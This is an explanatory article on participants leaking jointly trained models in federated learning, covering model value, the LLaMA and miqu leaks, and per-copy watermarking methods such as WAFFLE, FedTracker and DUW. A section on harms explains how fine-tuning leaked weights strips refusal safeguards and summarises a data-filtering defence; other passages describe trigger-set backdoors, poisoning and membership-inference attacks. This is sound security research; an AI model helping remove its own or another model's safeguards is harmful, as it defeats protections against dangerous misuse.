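# Model leakage by participants in distributed training: tracing, withholding and legal remedies

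## How participants in shared training come to hold the model

Model leakage is the unauthorised copying and passing-on of a jointly trained model by a party that helped train it. It occurs mainly in federated learning, where participants keep their data, train a shared model locally and send back only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people type passwords and private messages on them that a company may have good reasons not to collect in a data centre. Researchers have since proposed it for hospitals and banks, which often cannot pool their records for legal or commercial reasons.

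Participants in federated learning keep their data on their own machines and train the shared model there, so each one receives a copy of the model and can keep it. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, use the term "model leaker" for a participant who secretly distributes or sells the shared model. They regard the model as the property of the whole group and hold that any use of it therefore requires the group's consent.

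### What a copy consists of

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the results on. The stored numbers are the parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. The architecture is the plan of the layers, and it usually takes only a modest amount of code to write down. Someone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model without the training data or any further help from the group.

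The smallest network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues classifies handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs, one per digit, for a total of 199,210 parameters (weights and offsets). At four bytes each, these take up about 0.8 megabytes. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a memory stick.

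### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds between a server (also called the aggregator) and participants (clients). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides a round into five steps.

1. The server selects participants. Among phones it takes only those that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi; among a handful of hospitals it can simply take all of them.
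2. The server sends each selected participant the current parameters, $w_t$, together with a program for training them.
3. Each participant $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch $b$ of examples, calculates how the error $\ell$ would change with each parameter, and moves all parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data it has its own version, $w^k_{t+1}$.
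4. The participants send their versions back, or just the differences from $w_t$, and the server averages them, giving more weight to those with more data.
5. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

When all $K$ participants take part, the averaging formula is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records. Their weights in the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return the values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 for some parameter, its new value is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29. The server does the same for every other parameter.

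In this algorithm, the server cannot leave out step 2 or send less than the full model. A small experiment by McMahan and colleagues helps to explain why. They trained two networks to read digits, each on 600 different examples, and then averaged the parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. Averaging depends on a common starting point, so the server sends every participant the same parameters at the start of each round.

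In their survey, Avent and colleagues describe the versions that devices receive in this way as an "ephemeral" part of training, which the device does not use for its everyday predictions. Software that works as intended treats them this way, but the survey's list of threats includes participants with full control of their own machines, who can inspect everything the server sends. Such participants can also save it.

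### How many copies go out

When ten participants train a model together for 100 rounds, each receives a full copy every round, for a total of 1,000 copies. In plain federated averaging, the ten copies from a given round are identical, so a copy found for sale could have come from any of the participants.

The earliest of the 1,000 copies are barely trained and not worth stealing, but a model can be useful before training ends. If the versions from the last 20 rounds all perform acceptably, 200 of the copies are saleable, and a participant who drops out at round 85 already has several of them. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, therefore assume that theft can happen at any point once the model performs reliably on the participant's own task. They conclude that any protective mark must be in place by the time the model becomes useful, so a mark that the server adds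 at the end of training comes too late, which earlier work often missed.

Participants can still leak a large model, even though they usually exchange only part of it. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that groups training language models together mostly exchange small add-on modules (adapters) and leave the rest of the model unchanged, because sending billions of parameters back and forth is impractical. Each participant still needs a working model on its machine, made up of the fixed part and the latest adapter. If the fixed part is a public model, the adapter holds most of what the group has added, and it is also the easiest part to take. *FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for image generators. Participants retrain and upload only the network that forms the picture in compressed form, while the component that turns the compressed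 form into pixels stays fixed. Cheng, Gan and colleagues also expect that a malicious participant may resell the result.

### Institutions, devices and fragments

How serious the exposure is depends on who takes part and on how much of the model each party gets.

Training among institutions, called cross-silo training, typically involves 2 to 100 participants, according to Avent and colleagues. The server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round. The participants may also be business competitors. Leakage matters most in this setting. Tracing is also most plausible here, because the suspects are few and identifiable. *Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers only this setting, giving hospitals and banks as examples and assuming at most hundreds of participants.

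Cross-device training is far larger. Avent and colleagues estimate that training one model takes roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and 100,000 to 10 million devices in total. Each device probably takes part only once, and the server does not address devices individually, so it is hard to prepare a different copy for each. The operator may then send the finished model to hundreds of millions of phones, and anyone who fully breaks into one of them can read the parameters. An operator that does this has less to lose from a leak during training.

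In some forms of training, no participant holds the whole model. In split learning, a participant computes only the layers up to a chosen cut and sends the results to the server, which computes the rest and sends back the corrections for the participant's layers. A bank and a shop that hold different facts about the same customers, for example, can train together by exchanging intermediate results instead of parameters. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider strangers who pool their computers to train a large model. They cut the model into consecutive stages and give each machine one stage, with several machines running copies of the same stage.

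Giving each participant only a fragment of the model is safer than giving it the whole, but an attacker can collect the fragments by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. Long and colleagues estimate that if the attacker controls a share $p$ of the machines and each stage has $R$ duplicates, it is likely to succeed after roughly $1/(pR)$ time steps. With one machine in a thousand and ten duplicates per stage, that is about 100 steps, far fewer than training takes.

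Some groups train without a server, and participants average their models with those of their neighbours in a network. Every participant then holds a full model, and no central party controls who receives what. Most work on leakage does not cover this case.

### The standard threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. In the usual one for leakage, a participant trains exactly as instructed, saves one of the versions it receives, and gives or sells it to an outsider. Shao and colleagues assume that the leaker follows the training procedure because it wants the model to be as valuable as possible. The leaker's behavior during training therefore gives no sign of the theft, and the group learns of it, if at all, when a suspicious model appears.

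Beyond this, authors differ on what the leaker has to work with:

- Its own training data. With these it can go on training the stolen copy, which may blur a hidden mark.
- Every version of the model from the rounds in which it took part. It can choose which one to leak.
- Accomplices. Several participants can merge their copies into one, for instance by averaging them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that this needs no data and little computing, and does not harm the model's performance.
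- Several false identities. One participant that enrols as two gets two copies, and can then collude with itself.

*Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats every participant as a potential leaker. Zhao and colleagues make two more optimistic assumptions, that leakers do not know the server marks the copies and that they do not work together. The first is doubtful because the marking methods are public, and a participant who means to sell a model has good reason to study them.

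In nearly all of this work, the server is the defender. It prepares the copies, so it is well placed to protect them, and Xu and colleagues add that a malicious participant who had to insert its own mark could just leave it out. The papers assume that the server is honest, which becomes a problem when others have to rely on its accusations. They differ on what the server can observe during training and how closely it can examine the suspect model afterwards.

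| Work | The leaker | What the server sees during training | What the investigator needs from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Has its own data and every version; may try to erase marks | Only the participants' combined update | Answers to queries to prove ownership; parameters to name the leaker |
| Xu and colleagues | Any participant; follows the training protocol | Each participant's update | Answers to queries |
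| Zhao and colleagues | Works alone and does not know of the marks | Each participant's updated model; the server also has data of its own | Answers to queries |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | May merge copies with accomplices or enrol twice | Each participant's full copy | Answers to queries |
| Cheng and colleagues | May swap a marked component for a clean public one | Each participant's update and some sample images | Images that the model has produced |

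The last column reflects the distinction between white-box and black-box verification. In white-box verification the investigator can read the suspect model's parameters, while in black-box verification they can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. White-box access is much more informative, because parameters have room for a long string of identifying bits, whereas traditional black-box methods give little more than a yes or a no. It is also much harder to get, because a company that runs a stolen model behind a paid interface is unlikely to hand over the file, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues doubt that a group can count on forcing it to.

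Some published methods are hard to classify as needing access to the model's parameters or only the ability to query it. Yu and colleagues say their check needs no access to the parameters, but it begins by replacing the suspect model's final layer with a decoder the server has kept, which an ordinary query interface would not allow.

Zhao and colleagues formally define the goal of tracing. Given a suspect model, the procedure should return the number $k$ if the model derives from participant $k$'s copy, even after the leaker has altered it, and "false" if the model does not come from the group. Without the "false" option, the procedure would always return the most similar participant, even when an outsider built the suspect model independently.

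### Neighbouring threats

Three other dangers often appear in the same papers. In data reconstruction, someone, typically the server's operator, works out a participant's private training data from the updates that participant sends. In poisoning, a participant sends corrupted updates to spoil the model or plant hidden misbehaviour in it. In theft by hackers, outsiders with no right to the model break in to take it, whereas a leaker receives it legitimately and misuses it.

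### Watermarks, trigger sets and secure aggregation

A watermark is a secret, deliberate change to a model's parameters or behaviour that allows someone to recognise the model later. According to Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues in *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), a good watermark should barely affect performance, survive attempts to remove it, escape detection, and rarely miss a stolen copy or incriminate an honest party with a similar model. An ownership watermark is the same in every copy and shows that a model came from the group, while a traceable watermark differs from copy to copy and shows which participant received it. Shao and colleagues, among others, call the traceable kind a fingerprint, but elsewhere that word means a distinctive feature of a model that nobody added.

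The usual way to make a watermark readable from outside the model is to use a trigger set. The server assembles unusual inputs, such as images of noise or sentences containing a rare word, assigns each an arbitrary answer, and trains the model to give those answers while still performing its normal task. To test a suspect model, the investigator submits the triggers and counts the matches. Yu and colleagues call the share of matches the watermark success rate, and regard ownership as established when it exceeds a fixed threshold. If there are ten possible answers and the assigned ones are random, an unrelated model should match about one time in ten, so a model that matches on 95 triggers out of 100 has almost certainly learned them. This technique is technically a backdoor, the same device a poisoner would use, but used defensively.

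Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out that the server needs only this sum to compute the average. In the simplest version, two participants agree on a random number $r$. One sends its update plus $r$, the other sends its update minus $r$, and $r$ cancels when the server adds the two. Real protocols first round the updates to whole numbers in a large finite range, which, according to *DisAgg* (2026), has almost no effect on model quality. Some of the protocol's overhead grows with the square of the number of users, which limited a single secure sum to hundreds of users in the Google system that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes.

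Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, but it doesn't keep the global model from participants, because the server still obtains each new version unencrypted and distributes it to everyone. It can also interfere with tracing. The methods of Xu and colleagues and of Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues have the server handle each participant's model separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Shao and colleagues designed their method for a server that can access only the combined updates.

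### Four answers

A group that wants to train a model together has four ways to deal with leakage. It can give every participant a readable copy with a different mark in each, so that a leaker can be identified afterwards. It can try to make leaking impossible by never giving participants a usable copy. Homomorphic encryption lets them compute on parameters they cannot read, an enclave confines the parameters to a sealed part of the processor, and splitting gives each participant only a fragment. The group can also rely on contracts and courts, which tracing needs too if the leaker is to face consequences. Or it can decide that secrecy costs more than it brings in, and let the parameters circulate. The choice depends a good deal on what the trained model is worth to its owners and to a thief.

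## What a trained model is worth and what a leak costs

Replacing a trained model takes computing power, data and staff, in proportions that vary greatly between models. For the largest language models, computing is the main expense. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which show the cost of the most expensive training run on record rising from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions today, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

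These estimates cover only hardware and energy for the run that produced the finished model. In a 2024 study that also counted research staff, Epoch AI found that salaries made up 29–49% of development costs. Developers also pay for many experiments before the final run. In 2026, Epoch AI analysed three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took up less than half of each company's research computing budget. Someone who obtains the finished weights therefore saves much more than the cost of the final run. An honest competitor may also avoid some of this spending by learning from published work, though the evidence from the three companies is inconclusive.

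Companies that train together can spend far less on computing if they start from an existing model. In 2025 and 2026, five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly adapted OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how small molecules attach to them. Apheris, a German company that sells software for federated learning, coordinated the work. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the work used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for close to a month, or about 58,000 chip-hours. Assuming each chip rents for three dollars an hour, that comes to about $170,000, which is trivial for large drug companies.

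An outsider could rent the same chips but could not get the data. The five companies trained on 20,167 protein structures from their own drug programmes. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, so the private structures roughly tripled the relevant material. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* explains that a model's predictions are reliable only for substances similar to those it was trained on, so its value in drug research depends heavily on how much of chemistry its training data cover.

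### What members gain by training together

The most useful measure of a joint model's value to a member is how much it outperforms the model that member could have trained alone. Apheris, which sells the technology, reports results for OpenFold3 on 1,056 private structures that the five participating companies had kept out of training. The share of correctly placed drug molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact surface between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The joint model beat the best public model by 10 to 11 percentage points and also beat every version that a single company had trained on its own data. Because the test structures came from these same companies, the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of molecules, though the companies mostly care about their own kinds.

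The participating companies own the resulting weights by contract, and only members that take part in a project receive its model. Amsen (2026) wrote in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that the companies would train OpenFold3 so that the public tool improves for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the ownership terms Apheris describes. Four companies have since started a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly molecules bind to their targets.

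An earlier consortium, MELLODDY, worked with far more data. From 2019 to 2022 it brought together ten drug companies, with more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), every company improved its own models. The improvements were largest in predicting safety and what the body does to a drug, and they tapered off as the companies added more data. Joint training also appears to have widened the range of molecules for which the models predict reliably.

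MELLODDY's benefits were also uneven. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed a little gained more. A leak would probably make this imbalance worse. The company with the most data would have supplied much of the model's value and gained the least from joining, and outsiders could then use the model for free.

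Eli Lilly is the dominant contributor to TuneLab, a platform that lets selected biotech companies use models trained on Lilly's research data. Lilly estimates that the data cost more than $1 billion to produce, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*. The platform opened in 2025 with 18 models. Drug Discovery News reports that access is free for the chosen companies, but they let Lilly train the models further on their data through federated learning. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50. The companies' willingness to let Lilly train on their confidential data is some evidence of how much they value the models.

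### Why a free copy undermines the group

The appropriability problem is economists' term for the difficulty of profiting from what one produces. A producer that cannot recover its costs and make a profit has no reason to produce. Whether it can depends largely on excludability, the degree to which it can keep people who do not pay from using the product. A cinema can turn away people without tickets. A model that runs only on its owner's computers is similarly easy to protect, because the owner can charge for each query, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the owner's permission.

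Suppose ten companies spend $10 million on a model, and 100 customers each pay $200,000 a year to use it. The group earns $20 million a year and quickly recovers its costs. Then a copy leaks, and any customer can run it for $30,000 a year in computing. A customer willing to use the leaked copy will now pay the group little more than $30,000 a year, which barely covers the group's own cost of running the model for that customer. That leaves almost nothing to repay the $10 million, even though the group's model works as well as before.

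Real losses would usually be smaller. A drug company that must explain its methods to regulators has good reasons to avoid stolen software, and a leaked copy receives no updates or support. Some customers would therefore keep paying, though how many would depend on the market, and there is little evidence on this.

Long and colleagues discuss excludability for groups of strangers who contribute computing power in return for a share of future sales. These contributors must also be kept from the weights, or any of them could use or sell the model alone. Long and colleagues measure partial protection by the excludability ratio, which compares the computation needed for an attack with the computation needed to train the model from scratch. The ratio suits their case, where the code and training data can be public. It understates a thief's savings when the data are private. Without the OpenFold3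 consortium's data, for example, an outsider could not train its model even with unlimited computing power.

Companies can benefit from a model without selling access to it. The OpenFold3 companies mainly want better tools for their own research, so a leak to a competitor might remove their advantage even if they lost no sales. In TuneLab, biotech companies contribute data in exchange for access to the models, and a company that already had a leaked copy would have less reason to contribute. The risk of a leak can also do damage before one happens, if a company with valuable data stays out or contributes only its less sensitive records.

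### Two leaks by people with permitted access

The two best-known leaks of this kind involved models that their owners had given to a limited number of outsiders. Neither model came from federated training, but in both cases someone who had legitimately received the weights, or someone close to that recipient, passed them on.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications individually under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the models. BitTorrent users download files from one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Meta said it would keep giving approved researchers access, and it sent takedown notices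 to websites that hosted the files. It did not publicly name the person responsible.

The notices had little effect on what people did with the model. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop, and volunteers soon produced many adapted versions. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. The following month Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

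The LLaMA leak shows how quickly a leaked model can spread, but it is poor evidence about lost revenue because Meta was not selling the model. Yu and colleagues cite the leak as a warning for federated learning, where they think the danger could be greater because every participant receives the model. The comparison is reasonable with regard to access. However, Meta's recipients were numerous and had contributed nothing to LLaMA, whereas a hospital or drug company that leaked its consortium's model would be giving away the product of its own data.

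The second leak is closer to a consortium's situation, because the French company Mistral had shared its model with only a few business customers. In late January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and links appeared on 4chan. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's paid models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, and said the leaked version was compressed and watermarked.

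Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral find the customer. If it did, this would be a rare real-world success for tracing, but the customer may have confessed. Mistral did not force the upload offline, and Mensch only suggested on its page that the uploader consider giving credit. Hobbyists converted the compressed files back into a format suitable for further training and combined the model with others. Four weeks later Mistral launched a stronger paid model, Mistral Large, and a partnership with Microsoft, so the leak did not stop it from doing business. A company that replaces its models every few months loses relatively little when an old one leaks, but a consortium that needs years to negotiate a project and assemble its data would find it much harder to produce a replacement.

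As of December 2026, no case of a participant leaking a model from federated training has been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare. Few consortia have trained commercially valuable models, a member could use a copy privately without anyone noticing, and a group that caught a leaker might prefer to settle quietly. Large companies with reputations to protect may also have little interest in selling a shared model. The likelihood of a leak is therefore unknown, and estimates of its cost must be based on what a model is worth and what happened with models shared in other ways.

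### Harms that money does not cover

A leak cannot be undone. When the owner of an online service discovers a dangerous fault in its model, it can correct the fault for every user at once or switch the model off. It can do neither for copies on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, makes this point about models that developers publish deliberately. The same applies to leaked models, which have usually not been through the checks that a responsible developer makes before publication.

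Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train language models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons. Further training on a modest number of examples in which the model complies can undo this, because the knowledge it was trained to withhold is still in the parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models that material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing protections added after training.

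This is encouraging, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering is also harder in a federation, where no one can inspect all the data, so each participant would have to filter its own. The risk mainly concerns general language models. A model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins has no refusals to remove, though someone could still misuse its predictions.

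The third harm is to the other participants, whose data a leaked model may expose. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker submits an example and uses the model's output to judge whether it was in the training data. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on models that predict the properties of molecules. The attacks could identify some of the training molecules in every dataset and with every type of network tested. Molecules from the rarer class in a dataset, which are often the most valuable for drug development, were especially vulnerable. Networks that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds appeared to leak less.

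The attacker in that study needed only the model's answers. Someone with a leaked copy can query it as often as they like, with no owner to notice suspicious queries. They need to have a particular molecule in mind, and a positive result shows only that some member of the consortium had it in its data. That could still be useful to a competitor working on similar compounds.

Language models can leak more, because they sometimes reproduce their training text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Popular books appear many times in training data, while a patient's record may appear only once, so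 hospitals should not expect leakage on that scale. Still, memorisation can vary enormously from one text to another, so an average is a poor guide to the risk for any single record.

Participants can try these attacks on the copies they receive during training, but they are bound by the group's agreement and known to the other members. A leak lets strangers try them too. Apheris says that it attacks its consortium's models before relying on them, and that these tests confirm the models do not reveal sensitive information. Such tests can cover only the attacks known at the time, and anyone with a leaked copy can use better attacks invented later.

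## The case for marking each copy so that a leaker can be named

Withholding a model from participants would be the simplest way to stop them from leaking it, but in federated averaging they need it to do the training. Encryption could hide the parameters during training, but Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) expected in *WAFFLE* that this would slow training, use more bandwidth and burden honest participants.

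Advocates of marking accept that participants will hold readable copies of the model, and they rely on the threat of tracing to deter leaks. That threat should work best on hospitals, banks and drug companies, which have signed contracts and have reputations to lose. Tracing doesn't have to succeed every time. For a company that would earn $1 million by selling the model but lose $10 million if identified, selling stops making financial sense once the chance of identification exceeds one in ten.

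Marking each copy differently can also clear innocent participants, because the group can rule out everyone except the one who received the leaked copy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that participants lose some anonymity, because the server has to know who received which copy, but argue that nobody can be held accountable otherwise.

In the methods below, the server adds the marks and participants train as usual. In some earlier schemes, participants inserted their own marks to prove they were co-owners. Yu and colleagues point out that such marks don't help find a leaker, who can stay silent when the others claim the model.

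### One mark for the whole group

WAFFLE, the first watermarking method for federated learning, puts the same ownership watermark in every copy, so it cannot identify who leaked one. Later methods use its technique for preserving a trigger-set watermark while participants keep changing the model.

If the server marks the model only once, before training starts, the participants' training gradually erases the mark. Tekgul and colleagues started with a marked model that gave the assigned answer to every trigger. By the end of training, it gave the assigned answer to about 27% of triggers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 15% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Marking the model only at the end would leave earlier versions unprotected.

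WAFFLE therefore renews the mark in every round:

1. Before the first round, the server trains the random starting model on the triggers until it answers all of them as assigned.
2. After each averaging step, the server trains the new global model on the triggers again. It stops when enough answers are right, or after 100 passes.
3. The server sends the marked model to the participants for the next round.

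The server has none of the participants' data, so it makes the triggers by generating images of random noise and adding a pattern to each, with one pattern per class. Every noise image with the "ship" pattern, for example, is labeled "ship". The model can learn ten patterns much more easily than 100 unrelated images.

With 100 triggers and ten classes, Tekgul and colleagues set the threshold for proving ownership at 47 matches. They calculate that an unrelated model would reach it with a probability below $2^{-64}$, or about one in 18 billion billion. In their experiments, 100 participants trained the model, ten per round, and the final models got about 99 triggers right. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and the extra training added about 3% to the computation.

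The method may reduce accuracy more in other networks. Many image models use batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its outputs according to their average and spread. Noise images have a very different average and spread from photographs, so training on them can disrupt these layers. When Shao and colleagues applied WAFFLE to two networks with batch normalisation and ten participants, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87% to 28% in one and from 90% to 21% in the other. Xu and colleagues later ran WAFFLE on networks of the same two types and found almost no loss. The damage probably depends on details of the set-up, so a group would have to test its own model.

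### A string of bits for each participant

To identify a leaker, the server has to make each copy different. In FedTracker, the method of Shao and colleagues, a shared trigger set proves that a model belongs to the group, and a separate string of bits in each copy shows who received that copy.

For the shared mark, FedTracker uses WAFFLE's noise patterns but tries to protect the main task while the model learns them. The server can't see the training data, but it can see how the global model moves from round to round. It adds up these movements to estimate which direction improves the main task. If $g$ is the next step of trigger training and $m$ is the accumulated movement, a negative product $g \cdot m$ means that the step would partly undo the main training. The server then replaces it with the nearest step that does not:

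$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m .$$

The server also leaves the batch normalisation layers unchanged during this stage. Correcting the steps this way improved accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points.

The second mark goes into the batch normalisation layers themselves, in the numbers by which they scale their outputs. Call the list of these numbers $W$. For each participant $i$, the server draws a secret table of random numbers, $A_i$, and chooses a string $F_i$ of 128 entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. It then adjusts $W$ slightly in that participant's copy until

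$$\operatorname{sgn}(A_i W) = F_i ,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry.

Suppose $W$ has three numbers, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and one row of the secret table is 1, −2, 1. The product is 1.0 − 2.4 + 1.1 = −0.3, which stands for $-1$. If the participant's string has $+1$ in that position, the server can change the three numbers to 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, and the product becomes 0.3. The real method has 128 such conditions and far more numbers to adjust, so each number changes only a little. The server keeps adjusting until most products have the right sign with some margin, so that small later changes will not flip the signs.

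To trace a suspect model, the server reads its scaling numbers and multiplies them by each participant's secret table. Let $b_j$ be the $j$-th product, $f_j$ the $j$-th entry of that participant's string and $\delta$ the margin. The participant's score is

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{128} \min(\delta,\; b_j f_j),$$

and the server names the participant with the highest score. Simply counting the correct signs would be easier, and it worked equally well in most of the tests. But in one test with 30 participants, counting identified only 23% of copies correctly, while the score identified all of them. The score uses more information, because a product that barely has the right sign adds less to it than one with a comfortable margin.

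Shao and colleagues report that FedTracker correctly traced every copy in all their experiments, which had 10 to 50 participants. When data were spread evenly among participants, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found that FedTracker identified only 50–60% of copies on CIFAR-10 and that accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points over all datasets. Most of that average comes from a single experiment, in which accuracy dropped from 92% to 68%. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so FedTracker's true performance may lie between the two sets of results.

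FedTracker's main weakness is that the investigator needs the suspect model's parameters to read the bit string. If the investigator can only query the model, the group can prove that it owns the model but not who leaked it.

### Why different triggers are not enough

If each participant had a different trigger set, an investigator could submit all the sets to a suspect model and see which one it responds to. This can fail to identify the leaker when a copy also responds to another participant's triggers, a problem called watermark collision. Yu and colleagues define a collision as a suspect model passing the ownership threshold for more than one participant.

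They tested the simple approach on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants. Each participant's triggers had a different 4-by-4-pixel patch, either random noise or black and white pixels. The model had only ten possible answers, so the server assigned them in rotation, and participants 0, 10, 20 and so on shared one answer. After four rounds of marking, the check traced at least 89% of copies to the wrong participant with noise patches and at least 87% with black and white ones.

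Yu and colleagues list the results for participants 90 to 99 in one trial with noise patches. The check identified the wrong participant in eight of the ten cases. In seven of these, the wrongly named participant had the same assigned answer as the real one. For example, the check mistook participant 90 for participant 0, 91 for 1 and 93 for 3. The eighth error confused participants 97 and 49, who had different answers as well as different patches.

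A copy that has learned to answer "ship" when it sees a small odd patch will probably give the same answer for a slightly different patch, because networks don't distinguish well between small patches of noise. Yu and colleagues conclude that each participant needs clearly different triggers and its own answer, but ten possible answers are too few for 100 participants.

### Adding answers for the server's use

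Their solution, Decodable Unique Watermarking (DUW), gives the model a second set of answers that only the server uses. Most image classifiers have two parts. A long series of layers turns the image into a few hundred numbers, called features, and a short final layer turns the features into a score for each class. DUW replaces the final layer with another one while it marks the first part.

The server first gives each participant a one-hot key, a string of zeros with a single 1 in it. With 100 participants, each key has at least 100 digits, and participant 3's key has its 1 as the third digit. An encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained to hide information in pictures, then hides the key in several hundred images unrelated to the main task. The altered images, called the participant's trigger set, look the same as the originals to people, but a network can learn to detect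 the difference.

The server then replaces the final layer with a decoder, a single layer with one output for each place in the key. Every participant therefore has its own output, however few classes the main task has. The decoder's starting weights are random but orthogonal, meaning that the weight vectors for different participants are at right angles to one another. If $w_3$ and $w_7$ are the weights for participants 3 and 7, then $w_3 \cdot w_7 = 0$, so moving the features in direction $w_3$ raises participant 3's score and leaves participant 7's unchanged. The server freezes the decoder to keep the weights orthogonal during later training.

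Next, the server trains the feature layers of participant $k$'s copy to produce that participant's key when they see its triggers. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{x \in T_k} \ell\big(D(f(x;\theta_k)),\, s_k\big) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta_g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $T_k$ is the trigger set, $f$ the feature layers with parameters $\theta_k$, $D$ the decoder, $s_k$ the key and $\theta_g$ the parameters before marking. The first term measures errors on the triggers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, because the server has no ordinary training images with which to check that the model still does its job. In one test, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 gave almost seven points more accuracy than using no penalty, and the mark still worked on over 90% of triggers. With the largest penalty tested, the mark worked on only 36%.

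Finally, the server puts the original final layer back and sends the copy out. The participant receives an ordinary classifier with no sign of a second set of answers.

Yu and colleagues tested DUW with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with 40 participants on several collections of digits. It traced every copy to the right participant, even after the participant had trained it further on its own data. Accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on the digits. After one round of marking with 100 participants, the server identified every copy with the decoder but only 6% without it. With 600 participants, the server still traced every copy, although copies recognised only 73% of their own triggers. The CIFAR-10 model was only 56% accurate, so it's unclear how the marks would affect a model accurate enough to be worth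 stealing.

To check a suspect model, the investigator must reattach the decoder, so the paper's claim to need no access to the parameters is misleading. The decoder takes the features as input, but an online service returns at most a score for each class. Ten scores aren't enough to reconstruct several hundred features, so the investigator needs either the model file or the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

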